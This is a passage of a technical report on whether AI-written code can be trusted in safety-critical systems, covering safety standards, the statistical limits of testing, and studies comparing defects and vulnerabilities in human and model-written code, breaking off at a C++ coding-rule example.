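# Reliability of AI-written code in safety-critical systems

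## What assurance of safety-critical software has to show

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can cause death, injury or serious damage. It runs car brakes, flight controls, infusion pumps, railway signals and the emergency shutdown of chemical plants. Safety standards, and the authorities that rely on them, call for assurance, which is justified confidence, backed by recorded evidence, that the system meets its safety requirements. For decades people wrote this code by hand or produced it from engineering diagrams with purpose-built generators. Large language models, AI systems trained on text and program code, can now write it too. Whether anyone should rely on the result depends first on what the standards already require of software, regardless of how it was written.

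### From a coding mistake to an injury

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) that engineers call IEC 61508. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment, and a hazard as a "potential source of harm". Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Safety is freedom from *unacceptable* risk, so a safe system can still carry some risk that society tolerates. The car industry uses narrower definitions. In those that the glossary *ISO 26262 용어* reproduces, only injury to people counts as harm, and a hazard must come from a malfunctioning system.

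A hypothetical but ordinary mistake shows how the terms relate. An adaptive cruise control holds a car's speed and brakes when the vehicle ahead gets too close. Its radar measures the distance twenty times a second, and the programmer averages the last ten readings to reduce noise. When the vehicle ahead slows gently, the average lags the true distance by about a metre and nobody notices. Then another car cuts in fifteen metres ahead, while the previous vehicle was sixty metres away. For half a second the average still includes readings of the previous vehicle, and the software delays braking. At a closing speed of ten metres per second, the fifteen-metre gap shrinks by five metres in that time.

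The averaging code is the fault. The late braking command is the failure, meaning that the system no longer does what it should. The hazard is defined at the level of the vehicle, as a car that brakes too late. Whether harm follows depends on who is on the road and whether anyone can still steer clear. Code becomes dangerous through what the system around it does, so the same ten-reading average would hurt nobody in a fuel gauge.

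This is a systematic fault, meaning that a mistake in specification, design or coding introduced it and that it recurs whenever the same conditions do. Every car of that model has it. Replacing the computer doesn't help if the new one runs the same program, and a backup computer running that program would also brake late. The IEC defines the resulting failure in Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014) as one that follows deterministically from a cause and that only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or documentation can remove.

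Random hardware failures happen at unpredictable times. A solder joint may crack in one car after six years and in another after eleven. Engineers can still count such failures across many parts, estimate a rate and add a spare. IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, which reproduces an ISO technical report, states that a systematic failure, by contrast, happens with probability 1 once the conditions for it are present.

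Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, explained that software has a failure rate because its inputs arrive unpredictably, even though the program is either right or wrong for each input. For example, if a cruise control system mishandles a certain kind of cut-in, and that kind happens once in 10,000 hours of driving, the system fails about once in 10,000 hours.

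### Integrity levels and the main standards

Some functions need more care than others, so the standards define integrity levels, which are grades of rigour. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a numerical failure target. For a function that runs continuously, SIL 1 means fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour and SIL 4 fewer than 10⁻⁸. The IEC allows no target below 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one failure in a billion hours, for a single system, on the grounds that complex systems cannot currently be expected to do better.

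ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), better known as ISO 26262, adapts IEC 61508 to cars. Its safety levels, ASIL A to D, determine which of its requirements apply. Engineers rate each hazardous event by how badly it could injure someone, how often the driving situation arises and whether the driver could still avoid the accident. Late braking by the cruise control is rated ASIL D, the highest level, because it could cause a fatal crash in everyday traffic that most drivers could not prevent. The level would be lower if nearly every driver could brake in time.

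DO-178C, a document of the American industry body RTCA, grades aviation software by how severe the effects of a failure could be, from level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to level E, for software with no effect on safety. European regulators accept it as one way to show compliance, through EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017). A manufacturer may propose another way if it gives an equivalent level of safety and the agency approves it.

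Railways and medical devices have their own standards as well.

| Sector | Standard | Edition in use | Levels, from least to most strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry in general | IEC 61508 | second, 2010 | SIL 1 to 4 |
| Road vehicles | ISO 26262 | second, 2018 | ASIL A to D |
| Aircraft | DO-178C | 2011 | level E to A |
| Railways | EN 50716 | 2023 | basic integrity, then SIL 1 to 4 |
| Medical devices | IEC 62304 | 2006, amended 2015 | class A to C |

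(The letters are a trap for newcomers: A is the strictest grade in an aircraft and the mildest in a car.)

Two of these documents are being revised. The final vote on a third edition of the software part of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's project record (2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The list of main changes includes new requirements for development tools and for regression testing (rerunning old tests after a modification), but it does not include code written by AI models. A draft of the next ISO 26262 is also in circulation, and ISO opened the ballot on the part about supporting processes on 14 October 2026.

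### Why testing cannot carry the claim alone

It is reasonable to require that safety-critical software fail less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculated in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that a critical aircraft system with this failure rate would still have about a one-in-ten chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems. It is harder to show that a program meets the requirement. The obvious method is to run the program and measure how often it fails.

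Suppose the software fails at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is then

e^(−λt).

A tester who has seen no failures wants to rule out a rate of 10⁻⁹ or worse. If the true rate were exactly 10⁻⁹, a clean run of t hours would have probability e^(−t/10⁹). To claim 95% confidence, the tester has to keep going until that probability has dropped to 5%, since only then would a clean run be a real surprise from software that bad. Solving for t gives

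t = 10⁹ × ln 20 ≈ 3 × 10⁹ hours.

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, state that showing a failure rate of 10⁻ˣ per hour takes 3 × 10ˣ failure-free hours for 95% confidence and 4.6 × 10ˣ for 99%. For a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a single copy would have to run without failure for about 342,000 years to reach 95% confidence.

Under the same rule, testing can show that software meets a modest target. SIL 1 needs 300,000 hours of testing, which a hundred rigs can complete in about four months. SIL 4, even at the lenient end of its range, needs 300 million hours, or 34,000 years on one rig.

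Other ways of framing the problem also lead to impractically long tests. Butler and Finelli calculated how long a tester would wait, on average, to see a failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The expected wait is 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Even then, a single observed failure is weak evidence. For a test with a 5% risk of rejecting a good system, they calculated a better than even chance of accepting one that fails ten times as often as allowed. Littlewood and Strigini took a Bayesian approach, which starts from what the observer believed before the test. For an observer with no prior opinion, the probability that a system will survive another t hours after t₀ hours without a failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). A thousand hours without a failure therefore give only even odds of surviving the next thousand.

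A fleet of a million cars, each driven an hour a day, would log three billion hours in a little over eight years, but members of the public would be riding in the cars during the test. Each repair would also require new evidence, because a fix can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain confidence in a fix from observation except another long run without failure.

Finding and fixing bugs has diminishing returns because the faults that show up most often are removed first. In one command-and-control system, nearly twelve times as much testing increased the mean time between failures less than fourfold. In data from large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error roughly once in 5,000 years of running.

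Ladkin and Littlewood accept failure-free hours as evidence, however many there are, only if any failure would have been detected and future inputs follow exactly the same distribution as past ones. A billion hours of the cruise control running on quiet motorways would therefore be weak evidence that it is safe on a ring road where drivers constantly cut in. Hidden dependencies can also undermine the evidence. In one assessment Ladkin and Littlewood describe, the developer had tried to avoid any dependence on GPS and was sure there was none, but the software soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

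### Evidence about how the software was made

The standards therefore rely heavily on process. IEC 61508 states that the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified, so it allows a manufacturer to claim that a function meets its target failure rate if the manufacturer has met all the standard's requirements. Those requirements are based on industrial experience and judgement. They cover specification, design, coding, testing, modification and the tools used, and they become stricter at higher integrity levels.

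DO-178C sets objectives for each stage of the software's life, lists activities that can satisfy them, and describes the evidence that would show they have been met. EASA expects the applicant to satisfy every objective for the software's assigned level and to produce the records.

This approach is reasonable because systematic faults come from mistakes, so a team that takes known precautions against each kind of mistake should leave fewer faults. A review of the cruise control's design might well have raised the question of what happens to the average when a new car appears. But it is a large inference from a team having followed the process to its software failing less than once in a hundred million hours, and nobody has measured the link between the two. IEC 61508 sets a numerical target for a safety function but does not require anyone to demonstrate the corresponding reliability of its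 software, which Ladkin and Littlewood call an apparent oddity. They think such demonstrations should be routine, but know of very few.

Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much confidence a development method's past success justifies. If a method has produced sufficiently reliable software n times out of n, and there was no prior reason to trust or distrust it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that is 11/12, so roughly one project in twelve would still be expected to fall short. The formula also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and they found no convincing measure of similarity for software. This assumption matters when the way of writing code changes. The experience behind the present rules comes overwhelmingly from code that people wrote, or that conventional generators produced from models people had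 drawn, and how much of it carries over to AI-written code is an open question.

Software can still be very reliable. Littlewood and Strigini point to American telephone switches, which reportedly kept downtime to three minutes a year until a large outage in January 1990. But it is difficult to know before software is used that it will be this reliable. Evidence from the development process and evidence from testing are each too weak to establish this alone, and combining them helps less than one would hope.

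### Requirements, traceability and the assurance case

In practice, the evidence depends on requirements, which state what the system must do precisely enough for someone to check. "The car shall keep a safe distance" is too vague to check. A more precise requirement would be "When a vehicle enters the lane closer than the safe distance, the software shall command braking within 100 milliseconds", which the averaging code clearly violates.

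Some requirements come from design decisions and not directly from a higher-level requirement. Engineers call these derived requirements. For example, the cruise control's original specification doesn't mention averages, but once a programmer decides to average ten readings, the software must discard the old readings when the radar picks up a different vehicle. Derived requirements are easy to miss because the person who made the decision may not have noticed that it created a requirement.

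Traceability means recording two-way links between each hazard, the requirements that address it, the design and code that implement those requirements, and the tests that check them. Following the links forwards reveals requirements that nobody has tested, and following them backwards reveals code that doesn't trace to any requirement. In a safety-critical product, such code is a warning sign even if it works. The links are useful only if it is clear exactly which version of each item they point to, so IEC requires unique identification of the safety analyses, source code, test plans and results, any existing software that goes into the product, and every tool used to create or test it.

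Verification means checking that each step's output meets the requirements set in the previous step. Engineers do this by review, analysis and testing, and at higher levels someone other than the author has to do some of the checking. A team that wants to use a tool's output without fully checking it may first have to qualify the tool, which means showing that it is dependable enough for that use.

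Verification checks software against its specification, so it can miss hazards the specification omits. If a cruise control specification doesn't cover cars cutting in, the software can pass every test derived from the specification and still brake too late.

An assurance case is a written argument that starts from a claim, such as "the cruise control brakes in time in all foreseeable traffic", splits it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. Engineers usually call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. A reader should be able to see why the evidence supports the claim and where it might not. For the cruise control, the case might cite a list of traffic situations, the timing requirement, the code review and a set of tests in which another vehicle cuts in. A sceptical assessor would ask who drew up the list of situations and how they knew it was complete, which even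 a large number of test results would not show.

### How a language model produces code

A language model produces code the same way it produces other text. Its developers train it to predict the next token, a word or fragment of a word, in a very large body of writing and programs, and adjust its internal numbers when it predicts poorly. They usually then train it further, including on programming tasks where code that passes tests earns a reward. When a user gives the model an instruction and any relevant files, it calculates a probability for each possible next token. The surrounding software selects one, and the process repeats until the program is complete. The selection usually involves some chance, so the same instruction can produce different code each time.

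A coding agent runs this process in a loop. Its software lets the model read and edit files, compile code and run tests, then returns the results so the model can revise its code. The loop may repeat many times before a person looks at anything. It catches many mistakes, but only those that the compiler or the tests can reveal. An agent working from the cruise control's incomplete specification, with tests that match it, could deliver the ten-reading average with every test passing.

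Any instruction also leaves many choices open. An engineer who asks for a program to read a radar may not specify a language, a library or how long the program should wait for a reply. The model fills these gaps with whatever its training has made likely. This report calls such a choice a model default. Like the programmer's ten readings, a model default is a design decision that can create derived requirements, but perhaps no person was aware of making it.

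It is hard to say how many engineers on safety-related products now work this way. No independent survey seems to separate their work from other programming, and figures for programmers in general are a poor guide to people who write brake controllers.

Some specialists doubt that AI-written code belongs in safety-critical systems. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Ladkin (2025) wrote that as far as he knew, none of the standards for aircraft, cars or industry made any provision for code generated by a language model. His quick answer to whether such code could satisfy them was "no", because the software part of IEC 61508 alone has more than 50 documentation requirements and nobody would rely on a model's output as assurance that they had been met. This is one expert's opinion, and it applies most strongly to a model working alone. A team that writes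 the requirements, reviews the generated code and keeps the records itself could supply those documents, but it would still have to show that they are true of code none of its members wrote.

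## Defects and vulnerabilities in AI-written code

Researchers measure the quality of AI-written code in different ways. Some count warnings from a tool, others count successful attacks, and hardly any count software failures in use. A short C function for cruise control shows how much these counts can differ.

```c
struct {
    uint8_t  message[8];    /* latest message from the radar */
    uint16_t brake_limit;   /* hardest braking the software may command */
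} cruise;

void store_message(const uint8_t *data, uint8_t length, uint8_t channel)
{
    memcpy(cruise.message, data, length);
}
```

The function stores the latest message from the radar. `memcpy` copies `length` bytes into `cruise.message`, which has room for eight, and C does not check whether they fit. If a ten-byte message arrives, `memcpy` writes the last two bytes into the memory that follows, which stores the limit on how hard the software may brake.

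A static-analysis finding is a warning from a tool that inspects code without running it. Clang-Tidy, a widely used static-analysis tool for C, has a rule against unused parameters, which `channel` breaks. Another rule warns about neighbouring parameters of the same type, such as `length` and `channel`, because a caller could swap them by accident. Neither warning necessarily indicates a mistake. The radar's driver may pass a channel number to every function it calls, even if this one doesn't need it. A security scanner would probably also warn about the copy, and that warning deserves more attention.

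A defect is a flaw that can make code behave differently than required. The missing length check is a defect unless the network software discards messages over eight bytes before they reach the function, and these lines alone don't show whether it does. A defect is also a vulnerability if an attacker can exploit it. Here, an attacker who could get a long message to the function, for example from a hacked entertainment system on the same network, could choose the new brake limit.

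A failure happens when a ten-byte message arrives while the car is on the road, the limit drops to zero and the car does not brake when it should. Until then the function may work perfectly for years, and a test that sends only eight-byte messages will pass every time. This one function could therefore count as three findings, one defect and, so far, no failures.

### A comparison of 787,562 functions

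Most large comparisons of human and AI-written code count the findings of analysis tools, because a tool can inspect hundreds of thousands of functions and nobody has tests for that many. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compares 787,562 functions that people wrote for about 34,000 open-source projects (285,249 in Python, 221,795 in Java and 280,518 in C) with versions that three AI models wrote. The models worked from each function's opening line, which gives its name and parameters, and the short comment that came with it describing what it does.

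DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder wrote functions in Python, Java and C. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo also wrote the Python and Java functions, but its gpt-oss-20B wrote the C functions, so the OpenAI results for C are not directly comparable with those for the other two languages. All four models date from 2023 to 2025 and are old by now.

The models' functions were about half as long as the human-written ones, averaging 7 lines in Python, 8 in Java and 11 in C, compared with 13, 14 and 26. They also branched less. Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a function, so a function with a single "if" has a complexity of two. Human-written functions averaged 4.0 in Python, 3.7 in Java and 6.0 in C, and the models' functions averaged 55% to 61% of those values.

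Shorter code leaves less to review and test, but Improta and colleagues think the models' code was shorter because it left out things such as error handling, unusual cases and input checks. That is plausible, and the cruise control function above is shorter than a correct version for this reason. But they did not check what the functions did, so it remains an interpretation. Shorter code also gets higher scores on some quality measures. The models' code scored better than people's in every language on the Maintainability Index, a common formula for how easy code is to change, but short functions with few branches score well on it whatever they leave out.

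The models' code was also more repetitive than human code. After the researchers replaced all names and values with placeholders, human code was the hardest to predict statistically in each language, and each model's code was more like other models' code than like human code. This is a safety concern because a model that reuses a flawed pattern could repeat the same flaw in many places.

### What kinds of defect

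Pylint checks Python code, PMD checks Java and Clang-Tidy checks C, each with its own rules. To compare their warnings, Improta and colleagues used Orthogonal Defect Classification, a 1992 scheme that groups defects by the kind of change that would remove them. They left out rules about style and documentation and sorted the remaining rules into six classes.

| Class | What the repair changes | Example of a warning in C |
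|---|---|---|
| Assignment | how a variable gets its value | an assignment inside an "if" condition |
| Algorithm | the computation or the flow of control | a loop that never ends |
| Interface | how a function deals with its callers or with other functions | a comparison with the wrong error code |
| Checking | validation and error handling | a return value that nobody checks |
| Timing/serialization | the order of events or the use of shared data | a call that is unsafe when several threads run |
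| Function/class/object | how the unit of code is organised | a parameter that the function never uses |

The missing length check in the cruise control would fall under checking.

Neither people nor models consistently had the smaller share of functions with at least one warning. In C, the share was 46% for people, 42% for gpt-oss, 46% for Qwen and 49% for DeepSeek. In Java, Qwen had the lowest share at 27% and DeepSeek the highest at 70%, with people at 34%. Selected results could therefore be used to support the claim that AI code is cleaner than human code, or the opposite claim.

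The kinds of warning differ more consistently. Nearly half of the warnings about human Java code were in the algorithm class, and the most frequent of these concerned functions with too many branches, which are typical of code that has grown over years. The models' code stood out for unused parameters. In C, Clang-Tidy reported 17,435 of these for people, 22,567 for gpt-oss, 52,932 for Qwen and 87,606 for DeepSeek. Many will be harmless, but the parameters came from the opening line of the human version, whose author presumably had a purpose for most of them, so a function that never uses one, such as a time limit, may lack some of its intended behavior.

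DeepSeek's code also did not check a function's return value in 17,010 cases. In C, that value is often the only sign that an operation such as reading a sensor has failed. In a safety-critical program, these warnings probably deserve more attention than all the warnings about unused parameters combined.

Some of the largest warning counts are weak evidence of defects. A single rule produced 202,259 of the 429,247 warnings about human-written Python code. It forbids using parts of a program whose names begin with an underscore, which by convention marks them as internal, and open-source developers often break it on purpose. In C, the rule about easily swapped parameters produced 96% of the warnings about human-written code in the interface class, although the C standard library contains such functions.

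### Security findings, and a reversal in C

The researchers checked security with Semgrep, a scanner that looks for known insecure patterns. Semgrep labels each finding with an entry from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered list of weakness types that the American organisation MITRE maintains. The first three columns below give the share of functions with at least one security finding, and the last gives the number of findings in C that Semgrep rated severe.

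| Who wrote the code | Python | Java | C | High-severity findings in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.6% | 3.0% | 8.9% | 13,565 |
| OpenAI model | 8.0% | 8.2% | 9.4% | 5,941 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 8.0% | 19.6% | 9.1% | 11,491 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 5.7% | 6.1% | 6.7% | 6,580 |

In Python and Java, all three models did worse than people, though Qwen was only slightly worse in Python. Much of the excess came from a few weaknesses. One is command injection, in which text from outside the program can run as an operating system command. Semgrep reported it 13,419 times in gpt-3.5-turbo's Python and 2,243 times in the human code. In Java, DeepSeek's functions wrote sensitive information to log files eight times as often as people's did.

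An earlier study by the same team, *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025), examined more than 500,000 samples in the same two languages and concluded that AI-written code was simpler and more repetitive but contained more high-risk vulnerabilities. This pattern did not hold in C, which the later study added, where human-written code had more high-severity findings than code from any of the models.

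Half of the security findings in C code written by people were classic buffer overflows, in which a program copies data without checking that it fits, as in the cruise control function. The human code had 29,164 of these findings, and the models' code had between 23% and 51% fewer. Other weaknesses were more common in the models' code. Race conditions, in which something changes between when a program checks it and when it uses it, accounted for 3,089 findings in the human code, 5,231 in gpt-oss's code and 6,593 in DeepSeek's.

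It is hard to tell whether AI models write safer C than people, because the functions differ in length and shorter ones have fewer places for a warning. When the high-severity findings are divided by the approximate number of lines, only gpt-oss still has a lower rate than people. The rates are about 1.9 per thousand lines for people, 1.5 for gpt-oss, 2.2 for Qwen and 6.7 for DeepSeek. These are rough figures, calculated from the study's averages and excluding functions that the tools could not parse.

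Which measure is fairer depends on whether the short functions do the whole job. If they do, fewer findings per function is a real improvement. If they lack error handling, someone will have to add it later, and the added code will have defects too. A further problem with Qwen's figures is that about 16% of its C functions were empty or too malformed to parse, and scanners report no defects in empty functions.

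Code length also explains most of the apparent link between complicated code and warnings. In human Java code, Improta and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between branching and the number of defect warnings, which fell to 0.13 after they adjusted for length. No measure of structure or predictability had an adjusted correlation with security findings above 0.21, for any author in any language. Low complexity is therefore not a reliable sign that generated code is secure.

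### Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 difficult tasks

Improta and colleagues then tested a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026. They had turned the most troublesome of their functions into a benchmark of 27,346 tasks. They drew 200 tasks per language from it, and the model answered each task once. The table gives the percentage of tasks with at least one finding of each kind.

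| Tasks with at least one | Python: people | Python: Claude | Java: people | Java: Claude | C: people | C: Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect finding | 62.0 | 63.0 | 57.5 | 64.5 | 72.0 | 68.5 |
| Security finding | 15.5 | 28.0 | 12.5 | 16.0 | 40.0 | 46.5 |
| High-severity security finding | 1.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 15.0 | 14.0 |

On the same tasks, Claude's functions averaged 99% of the length of the human ones in Python, 95% in Java and 79% in C, so the halving of function length may be specific to the older models. Claude's code had 933 defect findings in total, close to the 947 in the human code. The remaining difference was in security, and it was statistically clear only in Python, though it was borderline in C. In C, Claude's code had about as many buffer-related findings as the human code but twice as many race conditions (18 against 9).

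These percentages are not the rates to expect on ordinary tasks, because a task entered the benchmark only if at least two of the three older models had each produced three or more findings on it and had at least one type of finding in common. People also did worse on these tasks. In the full collection, 8.9% of human C functions had a security finding, compared with 40% among these 200 tasks. The table therefore does not show that nearly half of Claude's C functions would have a security finding in everyday use.

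The comparison with people is less distorted, since both were given the same tasks, but it is probably biased against Claude. The researchers chose tasks on which earlier models had done poorly, while the human version only had to be intact and reasonably substantial. Any flaw that Claude shares with earlier models therefore counts against it more often than usual. Claude evidently shares some of these flaws, since on 63% of the tasks its code had the same type of finding that had qualified the task for the benchmark.

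### What the comparison leaves out

The models in the main study worked only from short descriptions, which averaged about 25 tokens in Python and Java and 39 in C. The human authors knew the rest of the project, including what other functions would pass in and which checks had already happened. The description "Store the latest radar message" doesn't specify how to handle a ten-byte message, so a model given only that sentence has to guess. Some of the missing checks may therefore be due more to the descriptions than to the models.

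The human functions also had the advantage of coming from published projects, where other people had often had the chance to read and repair them, while the models' versions were first drafts that no one had compiled or tested. Engineers who work with coding agents today give them the whole project and let them run tests, so the comparison is closer to a chatbot answering a single question. The models may also have seen some of the original functions during training, which would make their code more like human code and hide part of the difference.

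Improta and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run any of the functions and so cannot tell how many of them worked. They argue that false alarms should not distort the comparison, because they used the same tool to inspect all the code. That holds only if false alarms are equally likely in each author's style, and the underscore rule in Python shows that they are not. A spot check of the warnings found no systematic errors, but it was not designed to estimate how many warnings were false.

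Scanners also miss many security flaws. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) recounts an earlier test of programs written by GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant. The scanner CodeQL found the weakness in question in 18% of the programs, while people who read the code found it in 74%. *SPLASH* (2026) likewise concludes from its experiments that static analysis misses most of the security flaws in code that otherwise works.

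Following a static-analysis warning can make code worse. In one set of web-server tasks that *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) examines, the most frequent warning contradicts the specification. Code that complies with the warning fails the functional tests, and it looks more secure only because attackers cannot reach a server that no longer does its job. Similarly, a brake controller that never receives messages is immune to malicious ones but cannot respond to legitimate ones.

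### Running the code and attacking it

The alternative is to run the program, check that it works and then attack it. For *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) started with 150 real vulnerabilities in seven languages, including C and C++. They removed the vulnerable code from each project and had an AI agent rewrite it at three scales, which made 450 tasks: a few functions, whole files, or a larger part of the project. The instructions described what the software should do but never mentioned security. One set of hidden tests checked whether the new code worked, and another replayed an attack on the running program.

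Six agents, all using models from 2026, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, produced working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. They produced code that both worked and withstood the attack much less often. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate at 25.1%, even though Anthropic's safety filter blocked some of its attempts, and the other five ranged from 16.4% to 24.7%.

In one attempt, the agent Kimi-K3 wrote a Java service that passed all 14 hidden functional tests but was vulnerable to all four attacks tried against it. The service imports uploaded files in YAML, a text format. Kimi-K3 read eleven other files for context, compiled the project and wrote 33 checks of its own, which uncovered a bug that it fixed. The attacks succeeded because Kimi-K3 used the YAML library in a way that lets an uploaded file control what kinds of object the program creates. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol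 used the library's safe setting. The instructions didn't mention this choice, and all of Kimi-K3's own checks would have passed with either setting.

These agents had the surrounding project and could compile and test their code, so a lack of context does not explain the poor results. Leaving more of the original code around the gap did not improve security either. Security stayed level or improved as the agents wrote more of the project themselves, and GPT-5.6 Sol's best result, nearly a third, came when it had the most to write. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to reproduce the original code, including its flaw. Their security experts read 20 failed attempts by each model and found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had often reproduced the published code from memory, including the vulnerability.

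The agents did best on memory safety, which covers mistakes such as writing past the end of a buffer, but only 34% of attempts at those tasks both worked and were secure. A bounds check sits right beside the code it protects, and careful programmers add it unasked. The agents did worst where the defence was an unwritten rule, such as which data a reply may reveal, and fewer than 1% of those attempts succeeded. This is a concern for safety because derived requirements are often unwritten too. A requirement such as "Discard the old readings when the radar picks up another vehicle" looks more like one of those unwritten rules than like a bounds check.

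Asking agents to write secure code helps. Wu and colleagues reran four of the models with a sentence added to every task, asking the agent to make its code secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol's security pass rate rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, while its share of working code barely changed. Two other models gained about 16 points, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained one. Every model still failed more than half the tasks.

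A second model might catch some of what the first one misses, but not all of it. For 198 of the 450 tasks, at least one of the six agents produced a secure solution, compared with 113 for the best agent alone. None of the six produced a secure solution for the other 252.

These results show that the fact that code works is weak evidence that it is secure, even when the code comes from the best agents of mid-2026. They cannot show that agents are worse than people, or that three-quarters of agents' everyday code is insecure, because these tasks were selected, like the 600 for Claude Opus. Each began with code in which programmers had left a vulnerability, so the original human version would score zero.

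### Easier tasks and newer models

The gap is narrower on smaller tasks. CWEval, a 2025 benchmark, has 119 tasks that each ask for a single function in C, C++, Go, JavaScript or Python. It also tests and attacks the resulting code. Santos de Moura and colleagues ran it on 32 models, with 100 attempts per task. The share of attempts that worked but were insecure was 30% for GPT-4o (May 2024), about 10% for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026). Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) wrote code that worked in 94% of attempts and code that was also secure in 66%.

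*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) evaluated Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the model Sonnet 5.5 on 48 tasks held back for testing. The agent's code worked in 94.2% of attempts, and both worked and was secure in 86.7%. For six tasks, the code was insecure in all five attempts.

The reported figures range from 25% to 87%, which could support almost any opinion about AI-written code. Much of the difference probably comes from the tasks. Each CWEval task calls for one short function, and because the benchmark is older than most of the models, its tasks may have been in their training data. Wu and colleagues picked hard cases from large projects. Product code is likely to be more like these cases, except that it is not selected for a known vulnerability.

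Results for C were again mixed. It had the highest share of insecure code for 27 of the 32 models. But CWEval also has C tasks that test only memory safety, and those had the lowest share for every model. C did badly on other tasks, such as preparing text for a web page, where Python has a ready-made function and a C programmer has to write one. The memory-safety result is more encouraging, and it is also more relevant to software such as a brake controller, which doesn't serve web pages.

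Newer versions of a model can also do worse than older ones on specific weaknesses. GPT-4o never produced an out-of-bounds read on CWEval, but OpenAI's latest models in the study did. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no integer overflows, in which a number grows too large for its storage and wraps round to a wrong value, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate among the newest models. Some weaknesses appear in only one or two tasks, so these results point to possible problems more than they measure how common those problems are. Still, a team that has tested one version of a model cannot assume that the results will hold for the next.

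Evidence on the models of late 2026 is limited. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) tested thirteen models that were current in October and found that more capable models wrote more secure code. On SusVibes, a benchmark built from real projects, the best agents still wrote working but insecure code on about four tasks in ten.

Kadam also compared 66 published techniques for improving generated code, this time on a single model, Gemma 4 31B. The security techniques reduced scanner warnings far more often than they raised the share of code that was both working and secure. Only one of the 66 techniques clearly beat generating several versions and keeping the one a ranking program scored highest, and that result could be due to chance. If a manufacturer presents a drop in warnings as evidence of safety, an assessor is likely to ask whether defects fell too.

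### When a vulnerability becomes a hazard

Security scanners rate a finding by how easily someone could exploit it, but safety engineers want to know whether it could hurt anyone, which depends on the system around the code.

Suppose the cruise control receives a ten-byte message whose last two bytes are zeros. The out-of-bounds write sets the brake limit to zero. This has no effect while the road ahead is clear, but when the vehicle in front slows down, the software calculates how hard to brake, compares the result with the limit and commands no braking. The hazard is a car that fails to brake while its driver relies on the cruise control. If the two bytes hold the largest possible value instead, a routine slowdown could become an emergency stop with a lorry close behind. An engineer would have to rate these two hazards separately, even though the same out-of-bounds write causes both.

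Several barriers could prevent the defect from causing the hazard. The network software might reject long messages. The processor might have memory protection, although this often covers whole regions and would then miss an overflow from one variable into its neighbour. The program could keep a second copy of the limit and compare the two before each use, or a separate computer could check every brake command against the radar. The defect would still be there, so the safety case would have to show that the barrier works and that the long message cannot disable it too.

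This can happen without an attacker. A supplier might replace the radar with a model that sends longer messages, and every car with the new part would have the fault. The long message might arrive only rarely by chance, but an attacker who knows about the missing check can send it at will, at motorway speed, and possibly to many cars at once. A billion hours without a ten-byte message would therefore give no information about the risk.

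Only some of the published figures matter for a controller. Buffer overflows, integer overflows, unchecked return values and errors in shared data can all corrupt a braking command. Nearly all the models that Santos de Moura and colleagues tested wrote code that allowed forged entries in a web server's log, but such entries usually cannot affect braking. None of these studies reports separate results for controllers. A safety team would have to trace each remaining weakness to the commands it could affect, whatever severity the scanner gave it.

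The reverse problem, code that is secure but unsafe, is harder to spot. The averaging code that delays braking after another car cuts in accesses only its own memory and gives an attacker no way into the system. It could cause a collision even if it passed every scanner and withstood every attack described here.

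## Experiments with generated code for cars, aircraft and embedded systems

Some researchers have tested models on code for embedded systems, the small computers built into cars, aircraft and industrial machines. Their experiments measure whether the code obeys coding rules and whether it meets its requirements. Code can have either property without the other, though people often confuse them. For example, cruise control software could follow every coding rule and still brake too late.

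### What coding rules forbid

C and C++ are common languages for embedded systems, and both allow a good deal of dangerous code. The guidelines of the Motor Industry Software Reliability Association (MISRA) therefore define a language subset that excludes error-prone features. In *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code*, Amilon, Sevenhuijsen and colleagues (2026) explain that the guidelines for C have three classes. A team must always follow the mandatory guidelines, may depart from the required ones with a justification, and should treat the advisory ones as good practice.

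Rule 5-0-4 in the 2008 edition for C++ forbids automatic conversions between signed numbers, which can be negative, and unsigned numbers, which cannot. This fragment breaks it:

```cpp
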